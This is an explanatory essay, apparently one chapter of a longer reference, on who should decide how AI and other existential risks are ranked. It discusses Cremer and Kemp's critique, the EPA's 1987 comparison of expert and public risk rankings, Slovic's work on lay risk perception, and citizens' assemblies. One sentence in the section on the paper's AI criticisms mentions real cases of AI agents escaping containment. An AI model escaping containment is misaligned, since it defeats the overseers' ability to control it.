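Most people who would die in an AI catastrophe have had no part in any of these rankings. Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp, who worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, made that complaint from inside the field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They also argued that a small and unrepresentative group had defined existential risk by its own moral views and estimated it with weak methods.

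### The argument of Cremer and Kemp

Cremer and Kemp called the field's dominant view the "techno-utopian approach". It combines three beliefs:

- **Transhumanism:** it would be valuable for people to become, or give way to, enhanced or digital beings.
- **Total utilitarianism:** the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing in total, counting everyone who might ever live.
- **Strong longtermism:** in some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best effects on the very distant future.

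Cremer and Kemp accepted that many researchers in the field do not hold all three beliefs. But the beliefs affect how risks are ranked because they shape the definition of existential risk. In Nick Bostrom's 2013 paper, a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" counts as an existential catastrophe. A society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology would therefore fall into the same category as one that died out in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would agree with this classification. Even among philosophers, one survey found that only 23.6% favoured consequentialism, which includes total utilitarianism. They conceded that an unpopular moral view may still be correct, but thought it risky to rely on one alone.

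Toby Ord defines existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential, without committing to a particular future. He proposes that people first make the world safe and then decide what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp replied that people cannot list the threats to something they have not defined. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but people agree much less about futures in which humanity survives. For example, some think a permanent ban on advanced AI would protect humanity, while others think it would waste most of humanity's future.

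Cremer and Kemp criticised researchers in the field for asking whether a danger could kill everyone, then favouring the dangers for which they can tell the most complete story. Climate change does badly on this test because scientists have enough data to rule out many extreme outcomes, but nobody can yet rule out a story about an AI system that does not exist. Cremer and Kemp preferred the methods of disaster research, which consider how a hazard combines with people's exposure, their vulnerability and the side effects of their response. For instance, a medium-sized volcanic eruption could be catastrophic if it hit infrastructure on which many other systems depend.

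Cremer and Kemp also feared that measures meant to prevent catastrophe could be dangerous themselves. The threat of nuclear war had helped to justify extreme secrecy in the United States and the president's power to launch an attack alone. Bostrom has discussed constant worldwide surveillance as a defence against technologies that would otherwise destroy civilisation. Cremer and Kemp wanted citizens' assemblies to examine such proposals before governments adopted them.

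One of Cremer and Kemp's arguments for involving more people was that diverse groups reach better answers. They cited Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a less diverse group of individually better ones. But that result applies to groups whose members share a goal and can recognise a better answer when someone finds it. Neither condition is guaranteed when people estimate the risk of extinction from AI, and two months of discussion between sceptics and concerned forecasters produced hardly any agreement. Cremer and Kemp's case is stronger when it rests on consent, because people can be entitled to a say in the risks they run even if their involvement does not improve the estimates.

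The paper also makes two criticisms about AI that are hard to reconcile. It objects that the field ranks AI highly on speculative grounds, yet it criticises Ord for recommending research on safe AI instead of delaying or stopping AI development, which it considers particularly dangerous. A technology dangerous enough to stop would seem to deserve a high rank. The objection about speculation has also weakened somewhat since 2021, because researchers can now study real cases of AI agents escaping containment, although they still have to speculate about how such a case could lead to extinction.

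### How the field responded

Cremer described the paper's reception in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. "EA" stands for effective altruism, the movement whose members and donors did much to build the field. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree, and the published version was the 28th. Cremer wrote that some reviewers, often senior scholars, had tried to stop publication because they feared that funders such as Open Philanthropy would take offence. The two researchers did not know whether that fear was justified.

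Several grantmakers disputed the prediction that the paper would anger funders. One wrote that whoever had made it "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The person who ran EA Funds, another source of grants, expressed interest in funding criticism of the movement's popular ideas. These replies are some reassurance, but a researcher who expects to lose a grant may keep quiet even if the funder would never have withdrawn it. Cremer's account gives no example of a grant lost over the paper.

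Other readers criticised the argument. One thought that the paper covered too much, often asserted what it should have proved, and did not fairly consider the idea of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. This reader also complained that it did not explain how a democratic process could include future generations. That omission is serious because, on the longtermist view, people not yet born have the most to lose from extinction, and no election or assembly can consult them.

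That reader also believed funders have a responsibility to limit the reach of arguments that are both wrong and harmful. Others strongly disagreed and wanted people to answer bad ideas rather than suppress them. The exchange illustrates Cremer and Kemp's concern, because a funder who decides which arguments are harmful also influences which risks researchers think important.

In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer still described existential risk research as "funded, populated, and driven" by effective altruists. That May, researchers at a workshop of the Oxford and Cambridge institutes wrote the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*. They called for more varied methods and perspectives and acknowledged that the field did not yet have them. The paper itself became a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024). The field had therefore made room for the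 criticism, but neither the statement nor the reprint gave the public any power over grants or policy.

### Who does the research

Kemp later helped to measure how narrow the field is. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched a large open database for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They found 3,437 documents and grouped them by shared references. The number published each year grew from about ten in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

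Authors in the United States and Britain, which have about 5% of the world's population, wrote around 60% of the publications. About 75% of authors were men, judging by their first names, and none of the ten most prolific was a woman. AI was the largest subject, with climate change a close second. Jehn and colleagues found that AI papers shared many references with the field's founding texts, probably because many early scholars were especially interested in AI.

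Nuclear war did not form a group of its own. The reason may be vocabulary more than neglect, since specialists in nuclear strategy can spend a career on the subject without writing "existential risk". The search would also have missed many technical papers on AI safety and work in other languages.

The figures support Cremer and Kemp's description of the field but do not show that its estimates are wrong. A more varied group might rank AI lower, or it might look at the same evidence and agree with the current ranking.

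Counting publications also understates AI's lead in funding. By Cremer and Kemp's count, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on AI risks by December 2021, about twice the $99 million it had given for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. In 2025, it gave more than five times as much for AI work as for biosecurity.

### When officials and the public ranked environmental risks differently

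The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced a similar dispute in the 1980s. Its head, Lee Thomas, wanted to direct limited resources to the problems that posed the greatest risks. About 75 of the agency's managers and experts compared 31 environmental problems and published their results in February 1987 as *Unfinished Business*. Frederick Allen explained in EPA Journal (1987) that they ranked the problems separately for cancer, other damage to health, ecological damage, and harm to welfare, such as damage to materials. They did not combine the four rankings.

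Allen then compared the results with opinion polls by the Roper Organization. The largest differences were these:

| Problem | Public concern | Staff ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste; accidents at chemical plants | High | Medium or low |
| Pesticides; indoor air pollution; consumer products; workers' exposure to chemicals; global warming | Medium or low | Relatively high |

The EPA's actual priorities were closer to public opinion than to its own experts' rankings. The GAO, Congress's audit office, attributed this partly to the dozen or so laws that governed the agency, each with its own standards. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, also blamed political pressure, bureaucratic habits and poor data.

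Global warming is good evidence for listening to experts, who ranked it high when most of the public was not very worried. Hazardous waste is less clear evidence, because the staff had estimated the risks that remained under existing controls. Waste sites may have ranked low because the agency was already spending heavily on them, and cutting that spending could have raised the risk again. Similarly, nuclear war may look less likely than an AI catastrophe partly because governments have worked for decades to prevent it.

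The staff had not meant their rankings as a list of priorities. They expected policymakers to also consider the law, costs, available technology and public wishes. But LSU Law describes the report as a "cudgel" used by people who wanted every environmental rule to pass a cost-benefit test.

The next head of the EPA, William Reilly, asked for a review, and the agency's Science Advisory Board gave the job to 39 people from universities, state government, industry and public interest groups. The EPA published their conclusions as *Reducing Risk* (1990). The review brought in people from outside the agency, but they were still scientists and other experts.

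### Whether the public was wrong or had different values

Allen thought the public mostly lacked information the staff had. People also tend to overestimate deaths from dramatic, well-publicised causes and underestimate deaths from familiar causes that kill one person at a time.

The psychologist Paul Slovic offered a different explanation. In a 1979 study by Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, experts and several groups of lay people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first, while the experts put it 20th. The experts' ranking closely followed annual deaths. The lay people considered nuclear power the riskiest item even though they did not think it killed many people in a typical year.

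Slovic found that lay people judge a risk by more than the number of deaths it causes. Their judgment also depends on whether they dread it, for example because it could kill many people at once and nobody could control it. It depends too on whether people accept the risk voluntarily, whether those exposed to it share in the benefits, and how well anyone understands it. Lay people can therefore see two technologies that kill the same number of people as quite different risks.

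Stephen Breyer, a judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm and the laws it produced had wasted money on tiny risks. He proposed that a small group of expert officials set priorities across agencies. Slovic agreed that lay people sometimes lack facts, but held that they have legitimate concerns which a count of deaths leaves out. In the same issue of EPA Journal as Allen's article, Terry Davies cited Peter Sandman's observation that Americans had come to see pollution as morally wrong, not just harmful. People who object to dumping for that reason will not change their minds when they learn that it kills very few people.

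One way to tell an error from a value is to give people the correct facts and see whether their ranking changes. Someone who wrongly believes that a waste site kills thousands of people a year should change their answer, but someone who objects because the neighbours never agreed to the site has no reason to. In practice, errors and values are hard to separate. Slovic's lay respondents expected an enormous number of deaths in a year with a nuclear disaster, a factual belief that an engineer might dispute.

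Extinction from AI has most of the features that make people dread a risk. It would be irreversible and uncontrollable, and it would kill people who never chose the risk or profited from it. But the Dutch families whom the tax authority falsely accused of fraud had not agreed to their risk or gained from it either. Giving weight to consent and fairness therefore makes both dangers look worse and does not settle which should take priority.

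### The claims of five groups

Domain experts can claim to know the subject best, and the EPA's experts were right to worry early about global warming. But people who already fear a technology are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers. The number of effective altruists among the forecasting tournament's experts suggests this happens with AI. Self-selection can also work the other way, since people who expect AI to go well are more likely to build it.

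Superforecasters, unlike most experts, have a public record of how accurate their forecasts have been. But that record covers only short-range questions, and accuracy on those did not show whose extinction estimates to trust.

AI companies' staff can examine dangerous models months before anyone else, but they may lose money or their jobs if a risk delays a release. Physicists had a similar conflict when they assessed whether their own experiments could cause a global disaster. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects that the acceptable level of risk depended on the personal standards of whichever scientists an experimental facility's managers chose to consult. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is open to the same objection, because the company's leaders appoint its members.

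Only governments can tax, ban or compel, and voters in a democracy can remove them if they use these powers badly. William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the EPA, argued that officials had to share decisions about risk with the public. But politicians who face an election every few years have little reason to spend money on a danger that may arrive decades later. No government answers to everyone at risk, either. If an American president lets a dangerous AI system go ahead, people in Nigeria could die in the same disaster as Americans, but they have no vote in American elections.

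The public bears the consequences of a bad ranking, and groups that AI has already harmed may know about damage that no expert has measured. But most people have little time to study AI, and the 1987 polls show that they can overlook a serious danger while it is still distant. Their interests also differ, so a patient hoping for a new drug may accept risks from faster AI development that a worker who expects to lose a job would reject.

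### Dividing the work between experts and citizens

A natural compromise is for experts to estimate how likely each outcome is and for citizens to decide how bad it would be. Cremer and Kemp proposed a similar separation, between the study of how catastrophes happen and the ethics of extinction and of different possible societies. The EPA staff had come close to this compromise by leaving their four rankings uncombined, which left someone else free to decide how much a case of cancer should count against a damaged lake.

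In the worked example near the start of this reference, risk A causes 0.8 million expected deaths over five years and risk B causes 2.5 million. If citizens decided that a death in human extinction should count more than about three times as much as any other, their values would put A first. Over 30 years, however, A causes more than five times as many expected deaths as B, so it would come first without any extra weight. Changing the period from five years to 30 raises the ratio of A's expected deaths to B's about seventeenfold. An official who chose the period before the citizens met could therefore influence the ranking more than the citizens did.

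The 2026 expert panel's results showed that the threshold for a catastrophe and the list of categories raise the same problem. Experts usually choose both before they estimate anything, and each choice affects which harms receive attention.

The acceptable level of risk is a value judgement too. Suppose physicists show that an experiment has at most a 1-in-50-million chance of destroying the Earth. That sounds negligible, but with 8 billion people alive it could mean up to 160 expected deaths, and few people would approve a building project expected to kill 160 passers-by. Physicists cannot use physics to determine which of these is the right way to view the risk.

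Even the probabilities are not purely a matter for experts, because the analysis behind a very low estimate may be wrong, as in Bostrom's one-in-a-billion example. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the point in general form:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Ord and colleagues used estimates of the danger from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. The original calculation of that danger does not include the chance that the calculation itself is flawed. Someone has to judge how far to trust the experts, and the experts may not be the best people to do that.

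Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always depend partly on values, and ask researchers to define their terms precisely and state their assumptions. A better version of the compromise would also involve citizens at the start, when they would choose the period, the threshold and the kinds of harm that count. Experts would then estimate the risks, and citizens would weigh the results.

Experts could also publish rankings for several sets of choices. Three time periods, three thresholds and two ways of counting future generations would produce 18 rankings. If AI came first in nearly all of them, the choice of method would matter little. If it came first in only nine, people would still have to choose a method, and choosing sensibly would require some of the technical knowledge they rely on experts for.

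### What the public would choose

Public opinion on extinction depends heavily on how the question is asked. In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested a version of Derek Parfit's comparison between peace, a catastrophe that kills most people and one that kills everyone. Asked plainly, only about a quarter of participants saw the largest difference between the last two, but about three quarters did when asked to assume that any survivors would go on to build a very good and long-lasting future. Cremer and Kemp cite the study as a sign of how much the framing matters. A pollster's choice of version could determine whether the public appears to want extinction prevented above all.

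Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments were much more concerned about AI's immediate harms than about existential risk. This shows what worries people, which is different from what they think should take priority. People may worry more about fraud because they expect to encounter it this year, yet want the government to spend more on preventing extinction because they can't protect themselves from it. Others may be terrified of extinction but doubt that money would help.

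The forecasting tournament showed the difference clearly. Superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe more likely than one caused by AI, but still gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000. The EPA's comparison had the same limitation as most polls, because it compared the experts' rankings with the public's level of concern, not with how the public would have divided the agency's budget.

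A poll could measure priorities more directly by asking people to divide £100 between AI extinction, pandemics, nuclear war and AI's present harms. The pollster would have to tell people what governments already spend and what more money might achieve. The results would still depend on the categories, because people tend to spread money over whatever options they see. Listing fraud, discrimination and surveillance separately would probably increase the total for present harms.

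Citizens' assemblies give people more time to think. Organisers choose members at random, specialists present evidence, and members discuss it, often over several weekends, before voting on recommendations. Cremer and Kemp point to assemblies on climate change, which called for extensive policy changes and laws against ecocide, the large-scale destruction of nature. They add that people often become more concerned and more ready to act as they study a subject.

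The climate assemblies show that ordinary people can work through a technical problem and reach demanding conclusions. They are weaker evidence about priorities, because the organisers asked only about climate change and members did not have to weigh it against pandemics or nuclear war. An assembly devoted to AI might well conclude that AI deserves more attention, because it too would be considering only one danger. To learn what people would put first, organisers would have to ask one assembly to divide a single budget among several dangers. They would also have to choose the speakers, and members who heard mainly from AI companies might divide the money quite differently from members who heard mainly from people harmed by AI.
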